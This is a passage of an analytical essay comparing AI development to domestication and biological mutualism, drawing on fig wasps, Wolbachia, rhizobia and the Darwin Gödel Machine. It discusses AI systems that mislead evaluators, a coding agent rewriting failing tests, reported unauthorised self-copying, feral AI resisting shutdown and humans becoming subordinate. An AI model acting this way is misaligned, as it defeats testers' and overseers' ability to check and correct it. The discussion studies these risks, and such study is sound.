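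Boudry argues that a desire to dominate has to be programmed in or come from thousands of generations of blind selection. His example is chess engines, which programmers have improved for decades and which now far outplay the best grandmasters without having become any harder to control. The example refutes the idea that more ability at a task always brings a wish for power, but it is weaker evidence about systems that write code, use computers and deal with people, because a chess engine can only output moves. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, and that developers have strong incentives to build systems that do. People also lose some control over a system when they can't tell whether its work is sound, even if the system has no desires.

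The other main objection is that nobody is in overall charge. When a developer publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, competitors and criminals can all copy and modify it for different purposes. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that husbandry has normally worked this way. Thousands of people bred dogs and medieval crops without a central programme. Their varied aims produced many different kinds of dog, and he argues that similar variety makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

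This answer works for chosen traits, but people with different aims can still favour the same by-product. An advertising bot and a tutoring bot serve different purposes, but either will tend to stay in use longer if it is harder to remove. Dispersed breeding also makes mistakes harder to reverse. A company can withdraw a model that only it holds, but once thousands of people have copies, no one can recall them all. Boudry accepts that some people will breed AI for harmful purposes and compares them to cigarette makers. He is probably right to attribute the harm to human intentions instead of blind evolution, but the distinction makes little difference to the people harmed.

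### Traits that testers miss

Breeders can only select against what they notice, so a system that understood the selection criteria might behave well during testing and differently afterwards. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that the trait would count as Darwinian only if it built up over many generations without developers responding effectively.

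But a trait can slip past testers without a schemer behind it. Suppose developers copy each variant in proportion to its test score. Ordinary variants score 1. A variant with a hidden fault scores 1 + *s*, as a coding assistant might if it rewrote the tests that its code failed. Developers find the fault and discard the variant with probability *d*. On average, the faulty variant then leaves (1 + *s*)(1 − *d*) copies for every one that an ordinary variant leaves, and its share grows when

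*s* > *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

If developers catch half of the variants with a fault, the fault spreads only if it more than doubles a variant's score. If they catch one in ten, an advantage of a little over 11% is enough. The same calculation applies to cheating between figs and wasps, except that there the extra return that helpers get takes the place of detection by people. Selection by people keeps AI helpful as long as *d*, the share of faulty variants they catch, is high enough to outweigh the fault's scoring advantage.

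Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry*, their July response to a commentary, that testers of complex AI can judge only outward behaviour and will miss rare catastrophic failures. They are right about rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, testers who try it 10,000 times have a 99% chance of seeing no such failure. Once people use it ten million times a day, it will fail this way about ten times a day.

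Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always worked this way, judging dogs by how they looked and behaved without knowing anything about genes. That is true, but the method sometimes failed. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when dormant genes became active again. Growers could tolerate such mistakes and learn from them because a bad potato harms a limited number of people and the cause is fairly easy to find. The method is much less suitable for an AI system whose rare failures could be very large.

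Boudry also denies that today's language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth's misleading wing pattern helps its genes spread, while a deployed model's future does not depend on whether it fools a user. This is a fair description of most individual conversations, but not of what happens between versions. Developers keep and build on the systems that evaluators approve of, so a system that misled evaluators would be more likely to have successors. Boudry points out that laboratories retrain models when they find deceptive behaviour, and that models have been scoring better on tests of alignment, the degree to which an AI system acts in the interests of humans. The rising scores are encouraging, but they would also rise if models were getting better at passing the tests without becoming better aligned.

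### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Both camps discuss the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program described by Zhang and colleagues in 2025 that improves coding agents through repeated variation and selection. Coding agents are programs that carry out programming tasks by themselves. The machine keeps an archive of them, picks one, and uses a language model to write a changed version. It then runs the new version on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, to check whether a viable and interesting new ability has appeared. According to Boudry, the benchmarks are SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. Success on them largely decides which agents produce further versions.

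The agents' code varies, and the next version inherits the changes. The language model makes these changes, so they are neither random nor directly the work of human engineers. Comparing the program with dog breeding and Tierra shows why the two camps classify it differently.

| | Dog breeding | Darwin Gödel Machine | Tierra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the next generation inherits | Genes | An agent's code | An organism's code |
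| What does the copying | Dogs, in matings that breeders allow | The program that runs the archive | Each organism copies itself |
| What decides which lines grow | Breeders' preferences | Scores on tests that people chose | Competition for memory and processing time |

Boudry classifies the process as domestication because people chose the benchmarks and no agent copies itself in the wild. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry look at the direction of change and say that techniques like this one are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. They emphasise that the agents are getting better at coding, which is also the skill needed to improve them. Dog breeding differs in this respect, since a better sheepdog is no better at breeding sheepdogs.

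Boudry's classification is right for now, because people still decide what counts as success. But someone could make the program more like an ecosystem by changing only the test, so that agents earned computing power in an open market instead of points on a benchmark. It would still matter who ran the archive and could shut it down.

Designers who choose the test may still not get the result they want. Hendrycks describes a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for pulling a drowning child from the Seine. It kept rescuing children until people realised that it was pushing them in. The dog was domesticated, and people controlled the reward throughout. Similarly, an agent that found a way to pass SWE-bench without fixing the bugs would be selected to produce descendants.

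### Going feral

A domesticated population goes feral when it escapes human control over its reproduction. For AI, this would mean systems that copy themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and whose copies vary. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that such systems would probably evolve to preserve themselves, compete for resources and resist being switched off.

Müller and colleagues write that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They cite two preprints, from 2025 and 2026, and add that this is not yet a consequence of evolution. A feral population would also need computers to run on for long periods without the owners noticing, and heritable differences that affect how well the copies spread, because identical copies cannot evolve. Still, the claims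 weaken the older reassurance that AI systems depend on people to copy them.

Both camps expect feral AI to be hard to eliminate. An incomplete attempt to remove self-copying AI would favour the versions best at avoiding removal, just as antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Boudry nevertheless expects a long contest that neither side wins, like the one between malware and antivirus software. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

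Neither comparison is as close as Boudry needs. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that most computer viruses have no source of variation, so defenders have mostly faced programs that changed only when a person rewrote them. Boudry also mentions an exception, the large animals that early humans drove to extinction because the humans were so much more intelligent. That exception resembles what people fear from advanced AI. He answers that feral systems would also have to compete with well-behaved AI, which is plausible if people still have well-behaved AI of similar ability.

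Boudry and Friederich suggest that an AI system able to redesign itself would choose its own improvements, much as engineers choose them now. Escaping human control would therefore not necessarily subject it to blind selection. The criteria it used would matter a great deal, and at the start it would have only those that people had given it, on purpose or by accident.

The camps agree on some policies. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and the three authors want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an example of this problem, since both sides accept the same description of how it works but still disagree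 about it.

### Helpfulness without a history

If nearly all the wasps of a species pollinate, that is evidence that something rewards pollinating. Without a reward, the habit should have disappeared, as it did in the cheating moth *Epicephala impolliniferens*. An AI system's helpfulness is not comparable evidence, because developers can train an assistant to be helpful whether or not helping has ever benefited its lineage.

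One advantage of design is that people can make an AI system helpful from its first day, even if it gains nothing from helping and could never have evolved to do so. Two species can become mutualists only once each happens to have something the other can use and benefits from helping.

The disadvantage of a designed trait is that it depends entirely on its designers' decisions. A mutation that stops a wasp from pollinating will usually die out if non-pollinators leave fewer daughters. But a training change that makes an assistant slightly less honest stays until someone notices and objects. Copying a system exactly preserves its traits, but each retraining could change them.

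People can help keep AI systems helpful by continuing to choose the ones that help them, as breeders kept choosing obedient dogs. But they can reward only the help they perceive. In some fig species, wasp larvae probably eat better after pollination, and a wasp can't get that food for her young by only appearing to pollinate. An AI system that only appears to help, however, may be copied as often as one that does.

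## Partners that do not reproduce together

People may copy an AI system that only appears to help them as readily as one that does. By contrast, when a microbe passes only from an animal to its young, weakening the animal leaves fewer young to carry the microbe, whether or not anything detects the harm. Biologists call this route vertical transmission. In horizontal transmission, a host acquires its partner from the environment or from unrelated hosts, as people catch colds from each other.

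Vertical transmission produces strong partner fidelity feedback because the two partners prosper or fail together, and neither has to recognise or respond to a cheater.

### How much inheritance it takes

Many symbionts spread by both routes, so the practical question is how much of the spread has to be vertical. A simplified model gives an answer. Let *x* be the amount of help that a symbiont gives its host. The symbiont's fitness is

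*v*·*H*(*x*) + (1 − *v*)·*h*(*x*)

where *v* is the share of its transmission that is vertical, *H* is its spread through the host's offspring and *h* is its spread to new hosts. Help raises *H* because a healthier host has more young. It may lower *h*, because whatever the symbiont spends on its host it can't spend on making copies that leave.

Suppose each extra unit of help raises *H* by 2 and lowers *h* by 1. The symbiont's fitness then changes by 2*v* − (1 − *v*), or 3*v* − 1, per unit, so selection favours more help only when *v*, the vertical share of transmission, exceeds one third. A unit of help adds 0.5 to fitness if half of transmission is vertical, and subtracts 0.4 if a fifth is. The 2 and the 1 are invented, and the threshold depends on them. If each unit lowered *h* by 4 instead, *v* would have to exceed two thirds.

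For a chatbot, *v* is about zero, because a company runs more copies when it expects more use, regardless of whether its present users have children. A user with six children does not pass a copy of the chatbot to each of them, and the company loses one subscription when a user dies childless.

Partners can share a fate without reproducing together, so some fidelity feedback might still arise through money, because people who prosper can spend more on AI. Suppose a company spends an extra $10 a year per user on making its assistant more helpful, each user becomes $1,000 richer as a result, and people spend 2% of any extra income on AI. Each user then spends $20 more, spread across all suppliers. A company with a quarter of the market gets back $5 per user and loses money, and it would need more than half the market to gain. The company might also win customers from its rivals by being more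 helpful, but that would be partner choice, which works only if customers can tell who helped them.

### Viruses, algae and flies

Biologists have tested the link between inheritance and help by changing how symbionts spread. Bull, Molineux and Rice did this in 1991 using filamentous phages, thread-shaped viruses that burden the bacteria they infect without killing them. These phages can spread by both inheritance and infection. *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* explains that infected cells pass M13 to their daughter cells when they divide, and that cells that have lost the virus can catch it again. The phages in the 1991 experiment carried genes for antibiotic resistance, which could benefit the bacteria. The researchers repeatedly moved samples of the bacteria into fresh cultures under conditions that allowed only vertical transmission,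 from parent cell to daughter cell.

The phages became less harmful and lost the ability to infect new cells. According to National Geographic's *From Enemies to Friends*, viruses in this research became much milder within a few dozen generations. The loss of infectiousness means that *v* in the model can itself evolve. A phage that can no longer leave has nothing to gain by harming its host. But researchers had given the phages a useful gene at the start, so the experiment shows how a benefit can grow and a cost can shrink, and is weaker evidence of how a pure parasite would first become useful.

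Messenger, Molineux and Bull (1999), in *Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off*, combined the two routes by having another phage infect new bacteria only at fixed intervals. Virulence, the harm an infection does, followed a trade-off, which the falling *h* in the model represents.

Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, found that changing the route of transmission was enough to move a mutualist toward parasitism. They studied helpful algae that live in jellyfish, which mostly acquire them from seawater. In one laboratory treatment, the algae passed only from parent jellyfish to offspring. In the other, they spread infectiously between hosts, so an alga could leave many descendants even if its own host did badly. The infectious algae came to multiply faster inside the jellyfish and disperse from them at higher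 rates, and their hosts grew and reproduced less than those with inherited algae.

The best evidence from nature comes from fruit flies in California. *Wolbachia* are bacteria that live inside insect cells and pass from mothers to their eggs. In the 1980s, biologists found a strain in southern Californian flies that cut the number of eggs females laid in the laboratory by 15 to 20%. The strain still spread more than 700 kilometres north within a decade.

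*Wolbachia* bacteria spread through fly populations by reducing the fertility of uninfected females. When an infected male mates with an uninfected female, many of the eggs fail to hatch, while infected females are immune to the effect. *From Parasite to Mutualist* (Weeks, Turelli and colleagues, 2007) puts the hatch rate of the affected eggs in the wild at about 55% of normal. In the many populations where 94% of males were infected, an uninfected female could therefore expect about 58% of the offspring she would have had without *Wolbachia*. An infected female who laid a tenth fewer eggs still had roughly 90%. She did better than her uninfected neighbours but worse than if the bacteria had never existed, so the relationship was parasitism by the no-interaction baseline, even though nearly every fly was infected.

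The bacteria later changed from lowering the flies' egg production to raising it. Weeks and colleagues collected flies in 2004 and bred 11 family lines from them. They cured part of each line with an antibiotic, then crossed cured and infected flies so that the two groups had similar genes. Over ten days, the infected females laid 10.4% more eggs than the cured ones (margin of error 2.6 to 18.2%), whereas in older data they had laid 19.4% fewer. The wild flies had gone through about 200 generations between 1988 and 2002.

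The bacteria could have caused the change, or the flies might have evolved to tolerate the infection. To find out, the researchers used a line of flies collected in 1988 and kept in the laboratory ever since. Over five generations of crossing, they put the old bacteria into modern flies and modern bacteria into the old flies. The number of eggs a female laid depended on which bacteria she carried, and her own genes made no detectable difference.

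The sabotage had not weakened at all, because selection among the bacteria did not act on it. Among infected flies, a bacterial variant succeeds in proportion to *F*(1 − μ), where *F* is the number of eggs its host lays relative to an uninfected fly and μ is the share of eggs that fail to inherit the infection. Sabotage does not appear in the formula because every infected female is immune to it, whichever variant she carries. Selection therefore favored variants whose hosts laid more eggs. Weeks and colleagues estimate this advantage in the wild at around 5% per generation. At that rate, a variant found in one infected fly in 10,000 would reach about 63% of them after 200 generations. With a 1% advantage, it would still be in fewer than one in 1,000.

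The evidence from wild flies is weaker than the laboratory evidence. In nine comparisons of more than 1,000 wild-caught females, infected flies laid on average 92% as many eggs as uninfected ones in 1988–89 and 103% as many in 1992–93, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. There was also no comparison group in which the bacteria spread horizontally. The Californian flies show that the predicted change can happen within decades in nature, but the jellyfish experiment is better evidence that the route of transmission causes it.

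Inheritance does not always produce mild partners. Chrostek and Teixeira (2015), in *Mutualism Breakdown by Amplification of Wolbachia Genes*, studied an inherited variant in another species of fruit fly that multiplies massively and shortens its host's life, and traced the harm to extra copies of a stretch of eight genes. A harmless inherited partner can also die out. About 4.5% of the eggs of infected wild Californian flies did not inherit the bacteria, so a strain that neither helped nor sabotaged would have shrunk by that much every generation. *Evolution of temperate pathogens* reports Molineux's suggestion that many vertically transmitted pathogens are slowly dying out.

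### Mutualisms without inheritance

Mutualisms in which each generation finds its own partners are common, though they should be rare if helpful partners had to be inherited. A summary of the grant behind the jellyfish experiment, on the research database Grantome, calls them "an unsolved problem in biology". The jellyfish are one example. In the wild they get their algae mostly from the sea, and these algae are still mutualists.

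Figs and their pollinating wasps also reproduce separately. A fig's seeds grow into trees without wasps, which get their first pollinators from elsewhere. The tree does get some fidelity feedback, because the wasps it raises carry its pollen to other trees. A wasp gets almost none from the seeds she helps to make, because her daughters leave and breed in other figs. In the model, *v* is zero for the wasp, as it is for the chatbot.

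Horizontal transmission even has an advantage. *Multiple Symbiont Acquisition Strategies as an Adaptive Mechanism*, a study of a coral, points out that offspring that inherit their partners may settle where those partners do badly, while offspring that pick up new ones may find some better suited to the place. However, each generation risks not finding a good partner.

The model can accommodate all this if *h* does not always fall with help. Sachs and Wilcox detected a trade-off between the harm that algae did to their hosts and the algae's own fitness, and suggest that such trade-offs may keep partnerships spread by infection stable. An alga that badly damages its jellyfish has less of a host to spread from. Some fig wasps probably have better-fed young when they pollinate. *h* can also rise with help because hosts pick better partners or penalise worse ones, which is the main alternative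 to inheritance as a safeguard.

The absence of vertical transmission therefore doesn't show that AI systems will become parasites. When *v* is zero, fitness is just *h*(*x*), so the outcome depends on whether systems that help people more also spread more. Over some range they probably do, because companies have reason to copy an assistant that customers find useful. But an assistant that leaves its users lonelier or less capable will spread just as much unless somebody notices and acts on it. *Wolbachia*, by contrast, reduce their own numbers when they reduce the number of eggs a fly lays.

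### When partners become one individual

When two partners always reproduce together, natural selection can act on the pair as a single evolutionary individual. Rainey and Hochberg raised this possibility for humans and AI, and in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) Rainey has since worked out how it might happen.

Biologists distinguish two kinds of transition to a new individual. In a fraternal transition, related units combine, as when single cells gave rise to many-celled bodies. In an egalitarian transition, unrelated partners combine, as when two different microbes formed the complex cell. Related units already share reproductive interests because they carry the same genes. A skin cell leaves no descendants of its own, but the body's eggs or sperm pass on the genes it carries. According to Rainey, the main difficulty for related units is evolving a life cycle in which the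 whole group reproduces. Unrelated partners don't share genes in this way, so they must first come to have the same reproductive interests and then acquire a way of being inherited together.

A union of humans and AI would join unrelated partners, but Rainey notes that AI comes from us, whereas the microbes that formed the complex cell had separate histories. He calls a transition autogenic when a lineage produces the new component itself and later reproduces together with it. Most things that lineages produce never reach that stage. Tools and language, for example, have changed human evolution without becoming parts of a new individual. Some products instead become parasites, such as the transmissible cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, which began as an animal's own cells and now evolve separately as they spread between animals. In some laboratory populations of microbes,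 mutant cells that exploited a group came to act as the seeds of new groups, so an offshoot that starts as a cheater can become part of the group's life cycle.

AI's origin would not affect what selection did afterwards. Rainey thinks the distinction matters because people are used to seeing AI as a tool and might not notice if it became something else. He does not predict that it will. *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2026) describes the AI case as a thought experiment about how to recognise such a transition.

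In the first of three scenarios Rainey describes, AI systems persist and shape people's lives but do not reproduce. Companies retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate, much as Lamarck thought acquired traits did. Rainey says that today's large language models broadly fit this description. His point is that current systems have no reproduction of their own that could be joined to ours, which is compatible with the idea of AI lineages, in which later versions inherit from earlier ones.

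Persistent AI can still change how humans evolve. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology reports that Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this, including AI's influence on partner choice, careers and access to education. A dating service that matches millions of couples could well affect which people have children together. But the service spreads no faster if its couples have more children, at least until those children grow up and look for partners, and then rival services can sign them up too. The influence goes in one direction, and the service and its users do not reproduce together. Rainey's borderline case is a society whose institutions let people reproduce only with a particular AI system. Human reproductive success would then depend on the partnership, although the human-AI pair would still have no offspring of its own.

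Rainey's second possibility is AI that copies itself, varies and evolves, and then forms a lasting partnership with humans. This would need self-copying systems with heritable differences, and people would have to be reliably coupled to particular AI lineages. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite reports of AI systems copying themselves, but these bear only on the first requirement. Rainey expects such lineages to develop interests that conflict with ours, and says the partnership would need policing, sanctions or partner choice to hold together. He also says that reproductive interests could align when cooperation benefits both sides. This is the least secure step, because a self-copying system would start with *v* near zero, and mutual benefit alone did not stop the jellyfish's algae from becoming more harmful once they could spread between hosts.

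### AI passed from parents to children

The third possibility, which Rainey considers the clearest candidate, is that families would pass AI systems down, so that a child receives a system derived from the ones its parents used. In his earlier paper, Rainey argued that this takes only a rule, kept up by society, that algorithms be copied from the parents' devices to the child's. Nothing would have to be put into human DNA. Human-AI pairs would then differ from one another, some would leave more children than others, and the children would resemble their parents in both the human and the AI part. Families already pass on phones, subscriptions and settings, but not by any stable rule.

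A rule like this could exist within a few years, which is presumably why Rainey called some such transitions "imminently realizable". But it would have to do more than he specifies, because vertical transmission favours help only if horizontal transmission is limited. Suppose that over 25 years a couple's AI passes to two children, while other households copy it, or its distinctive features, 50 times. Only 2 of the 52 copies are vertical, so *v* is about 4%, far below the one third needed in the earlier calculation. For *v* to exceed one third, the family's AI could spread to at most three other households in a generation. Software that people could copy so rarely would be very unlike today's, and even then a company that sent the same update to every device would wipe out most of the inherited differences.

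Selection on families would also be slow. The Californian bacteria changed over around 200 fly generations, which took less than 20 years. In humans, 200 generations take about 5,000 years. Lo and Zhao estimate that there are 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation, which suggests that AI would change for other reasons far faster than selection on families could shape it. Parents also have the coral's problem in an extreme form, because an AI system inherited from one's mother would be decades out of date and most people would want a new one.

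This is one of several proposals about humans as parts of a larger individual. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* introduces a collection of papers. In that collection, Andersson and Czárán treat closed groups of people, together with their culture, as such individuals, and date their origin to more than half a million years ago. If they are right, human evolution has already incorporated something people made, through groups instead of parents and children. Whether a human-AI pair would think as one is a separate question. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation would make an evolutionary individual a cognitive one as well.

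### Businesses that copy themselves

Rainey's most plausible suggestion concerns businesses rather than families. Businesses vary and compete, but they seldom reproduce. A good bakery can open a second branch, but its owner has to train new staff, and much of what made the first one good is in the heads of its workers. Rainey proposes that AI could change this. If a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions were held in portable AI systems, the firm could copy them to a new place and recruit people there to work with them. The new firm would resemble its parent and could be copied in turn. Market competition would then favour the kinds of firm that left the most descendants like themselves.

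Schönfeldt, whom Rainey credits with helping to form this idea, develops it in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. He imagines organisations where humans and AI agents work together like colleagues. The agents learn from the people and copy their own code into a daughter organisation, which hires and trains new people where it needs them. Organisations that don't acquire enough resources can't replicate. Schönfeldt calls his results preliminary. They rest on theoretical analysis and include no data on real firms.

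Firms that reproduced by copying their AI systems would avoid the worst problems of inherited AI. A firm could reproduce in months, copying would be in its owners' interest, and governments would not need to pass laws about children. Chains already copy their manuals and layouts, so copying AI systems would extend an existing practice. It is unclear how faithfully AI systems can store a firm's way of working. If much of it can't be stored, new firms will not resemble their parents closely enough for selection to have a cumulative effect.

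The humans in such a firm would be in a weak position, because a new branch would inherit the firm's AI but hire strangers as workers. Employees' children do not inherit their parents' jobs. In the model's terms, transmission is vertical between the AI and the firm, while the workers come from outside, as a jellyfish's algae come from the sea. AI systems that made the firm prosper would have more copies, but would gain nothing from the welfare of workers whom the firm could replace. Schönfeldt argues that members of these organisations would have advantages that they lack outside. The AI agents would benefit because their copies multiply with the firm, but a person's advantage is likely to be pay, which need not mean more children. Rainey expects firms to choose, train and keep people according to how well they comply with routines and decisions that run through the AI.

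### The mitochondrion's position

Even if humans and AI merged and always reproduced together, humans might not be in control. Rainey's precedent is the complex cell, which formed from an archaeon and a bacterium. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which became the centre of information and regulation. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy, has lost most of its genes and works under the nucleus's control. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI "would confer no protection".

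The logic of the warning is sound. Fidelity feedback favors whatever helps the pair leave more descendants. If families whose AI made the decisions raised more children than families who decided for themselves, they would become more common, even though humans had invented the AI. *Wolbachia* show something similar on a smaller scale. These bacteria depend on their hosts' daughters to be passed on, yet they reduce the number of offspring that uninfected females have with infected males. An inherited AI could likewise spread by putting families without one at a disadvantage.

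The mitochondrion is a weaker basis for a forecast. Rainey says that the parts progressively lost autonomy in every known transition. This broad pattern applied to the archaeon too, since its descendants no longer live without the cell around them. But he relies on only one case on the question of which partner ends up regulating the whole. That case shows that the energy supplier can lose control, but not how likely this is when the supplier writes laws and can learn from the precedent.

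If humans and AI reproduced as a composite, selection would tend to preserve human health and fertility as long as humans did the reproducing, because a composite whose people died young or had no children would die out. Selection would preserve freedom or happiness only as far as these affected the number of children. Even the protection of health would last only while the composite needed people. At least one microbe has lost its mitochondria after it no longer needed them. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's account, Hochberg says a merger would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many earlier transitions cost the parts their autonomy and still produced more complex and stable organisation. But that stability belongs to the whole. Losing autonomy did not matter to mitochondria, which have no view of their own position, but it would matter to people.

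People could also repeal a rule that tied AI systems to families during the thousands of years that selection would need, an option the ancestral bacterium lacked. They would have to recognise what was happening, which Rainey thinks is difficult when the new component looks like a tool. They would also have to be able to manage without the AI. Rainey and Hochberg already count people's growing reliance on AI for memory, decisions and coordination among the early signs, and further reliance would make repeal harder.

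## How partners choose and punish each other

A soybean seedling takes in soil bacteria called rhizobia, rather than inheriting them from its parent, and houses them in root swellings called nodules. The bacteria fix nitrogen, which means they turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with carbon compounds from photosynthesis. Fixing nitrogen uses energy that a bacterium could otherwise use to multiply. Several strains can live on one plant, so a strain that fixes no nitrogen can still get carbon from a plant that other strains supply with nitrogen.

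Models in *Sanctions and mutualism stability* (West, Kiers and colleagues, 2002) count against the idea that strains help a plant because a well-fed plant grows larger and has more to give, since idle strains on the same plant benefit too. Partner choice and sanctions are the other candidate explanations, and *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* separates them by timing. A plant that forms more nodules with one strain than with another is exercising partner choice, while a plant that gives less to an existing nodule because it underperforms is applying a sanction.

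### Idle bacteria and wasps without pollen

Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003), in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, tested whether soybeans treat rhizobia differently when the bacteria don't fix nitrogen. They stopped a normally cooperative strain from fixing nitrogen by replacing the air with a mixture of argon and oxygen. They did this to whole plants, to half of a root system and to single nodules. Across these experiments, failing to fix nitrogen cut the bacteria's reproductive success by about half. Measurements on intact plants suggested that the plant may cause this drop by reducing the nodule's oxygen supply.

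The single-nodule experiment matters most, because a plant that responds to each nodule separately can punish a strain that fixes little or no nitrogen without harming the others. *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* reports that peas act on whole nodules instead of single cells, and only under some conditions. A strain that fixes little or no nitrogen could therefore escape punishment if it shares a nodule with a more effective one.

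Jandér and Herre (2010), in *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, ran a comparable test on six fig species near the Panama Canal. Wasps pollinate four of them actively and two passively. To get wasps without pollen, the researchers opened nearly ripe figs while the females were still in their galls and removed the male flowers. They bagged figs on other trees to keep out other pollinators, then put a single wasp, with or without pollen, into each fig and counted its offspring.

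Whether the wasp carried pollen made no difference in the two passively pollinated species. In all four actively pollinated species, the trees were more likely to drop figs that had received eggs but no pollen, killing every larva inside. Fewer young also emerged from the unpollinated figs that stayed on the tree. In *Ficus citrifolia*, unpollinated figs were 2.8% as likely to ripen as pollinated ones and produced 4.9% as many wasps when they did. Multiplying the two effects, a wasp without pollen left about 0.14% as many offspring as a pollinator.

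The researchers also checked wild-caught wasps for pollen under a microscope. All 2,151 passive pollinators carried it, but in every actively pollinating species some wasps had none.

| Actively pollinated fig | Offspring of a lone wasp without pollen, compared with a pollinator | Wasps that are alone in their fig | Wild wasps without pollen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F. popenoei* | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| *F. obtusifolia* | 44% | 71% | 1% |
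| *F. nymphaefolia* | 16% | 24% | 0.3% |
| *F. citrifolia* | 0.14% | 52% | 0.3% |

Wasps without pollen were most common where the trees' sanctions were weakest, as expected if sanctions limit cheating. Four species are a small sample, though the pattern held when Jandér and Herre accounted for how closely the species are related. They also did not know whether a wasp benefits from carrying no pollen, or whether her daughters inherit the trait.

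A cheating wasp's losses depend on whether she shares a fig as well as on how lenient the tree is. If a tree drops or keeps whole figs, a wasp without pollen may escape punishment by sharing a fig with a pollinator. If sharing protected her completely, in *F. popenoei* she would lose 33% of her offspring only in the 7% of cases where she is alone, an average loss of about 2%. In *F. citrifolia* the average loss would be 52%. Active pollinators spend 2 to 5% of their time inside a fig placing pollen, so in *F. popenoei* the time saved by not pollinating might roughly offset the loss. This crude estimate implies that cheats should do better in *F. nymphaefolia* than in *F. obtusifolia*, but the survey found the reverse.

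The protection also weakens if cheats become common, because they then share figs with each other. *Foundress numbers and the timing of selective events* reports that when more wasps without pollen entered a fig, a smaller share of their galls produced adults.

Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012) cite experiments, including one published by Kiers's group in 2011, in which plants also gave fewer resources to less helpful strains of root fungi.

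### Punishing a partner or cutting losses

These experiments show that unhelpful partners do worse, but some biologists doubt that plants evolved to punish them. *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism* (Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues, 2010) draws on the economics of employment, in which an employer who threatens to punish bad work must be prepared to carry out the threat even when doing so is costly. The paper reserves "sanction" for a host that does something similar, by inferring how its partner behaved and punishing it at some loss to itself. It argues that such behaviour is unlikely to evolve from scratch, and that published data on legumes and yuccas fit partner fidelity feedback instead.

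On their account, a plant puts resources where they bring the greatest return and withdraws them from damaged or unproductive parts, whatever the cause. A member of the team told the Harvard Gazette in *I'll get mine, Jack* (2010) that a plant would treat a cheating partner like "any other environmental setback, such as infertile soil".

The two explanations make different predictions about a plant growing in rich soil. A plant that only punishes cheats should go on feeding nodules that work, whereas a plant that only stops supporting nodules when they aren't worth it should shut down even working ones once it can get nitrogen more easily from the soil. *Reply to Kiers et al* (Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues, 2011) makes this prediction central to its case. It also points out that the soybean experiment assumes a plant can't sense the nitrogen gas around its roots. If it can, the plants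 may have been responding to the lack of nitrogen in the air instead of to bacteria that weren't supplying it.

In *The biological reality of host sanctions and partner fidelity* (2011), Kiers, Denison and colleagues objected that the employment model assumes a single clone of partner per host, when many hosts carry several. They also denied that sanctions must disadvantage the host. In their view, a host is distributing resources efficiently, and the harm to poor partners is a side effect. Weyl and colleagues agreed, saying this is what they mean by partner fidelity feedback. They added that their model still works with several partners, because a plant can respond separately to each nodule or flower.

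Much of this dispute is therefore about terminology. Both sides accept that idle partners lose out and that the host need not be trying to punish them. It is still unresolved whether plants have evolved any response aimed specifically at cheating.

There may also be little cheating to stop. Jandér and Herre noted that biologists had rarely found cheating individuals within an otherwise helpful species. This could mean that sanctions work, or that cheating seldom benefits the cheat even without them, and biologists can't tell which by counting cheats in the wild.

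Whether a person means to punish an AI system makes little difference, because dropping an unhelpful assistant to save money imposes the same loss as dropping it in anger. It matters much more that a host responding to damage will miss any failings that it doesn't register as damage. A soybean runs short of nitrogen when its bacteria stop working, and the shortage triggers its response. Some of the harm an AI system can do gives no such signal.

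### What choice and sanctions require

Both mechanisms work only if the host has several partners to choose between, can detect which ones provide benefits, and the reward or loss reaches the partner responsible. Each condition holds only in part when a person uses a large AI model.

A soybean can starve one nodule while feeding the rest. A chatbot user gains nothing by switching between running copies of the same model, because the copies are identical. The user can only choose between AI lineages, and two apps from different firms may run on the same model. People who want to compare lineages also have to pay for some before they know how good they are. Plants face a similar problem, since a plant builds a nodule first and adjusts how much it puts into it afterwards. *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* calls this pattern "pay-first, evaluate-later"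 and applies it to root fungi, rhizobia, figs and yuccas.

Identical copies of a model make blame easy to place. In a fig with several wasps, the tree may not be able to single out the one that brought no pollen. Copies of a model all run the same policy, so it doesn't matter which one gave the bad advice, and a loss to any copy is a loss to the lineage that produced it. An office has the same problem as the fig tree when it uses three companies' models on one document and can't tell which introduced the error.

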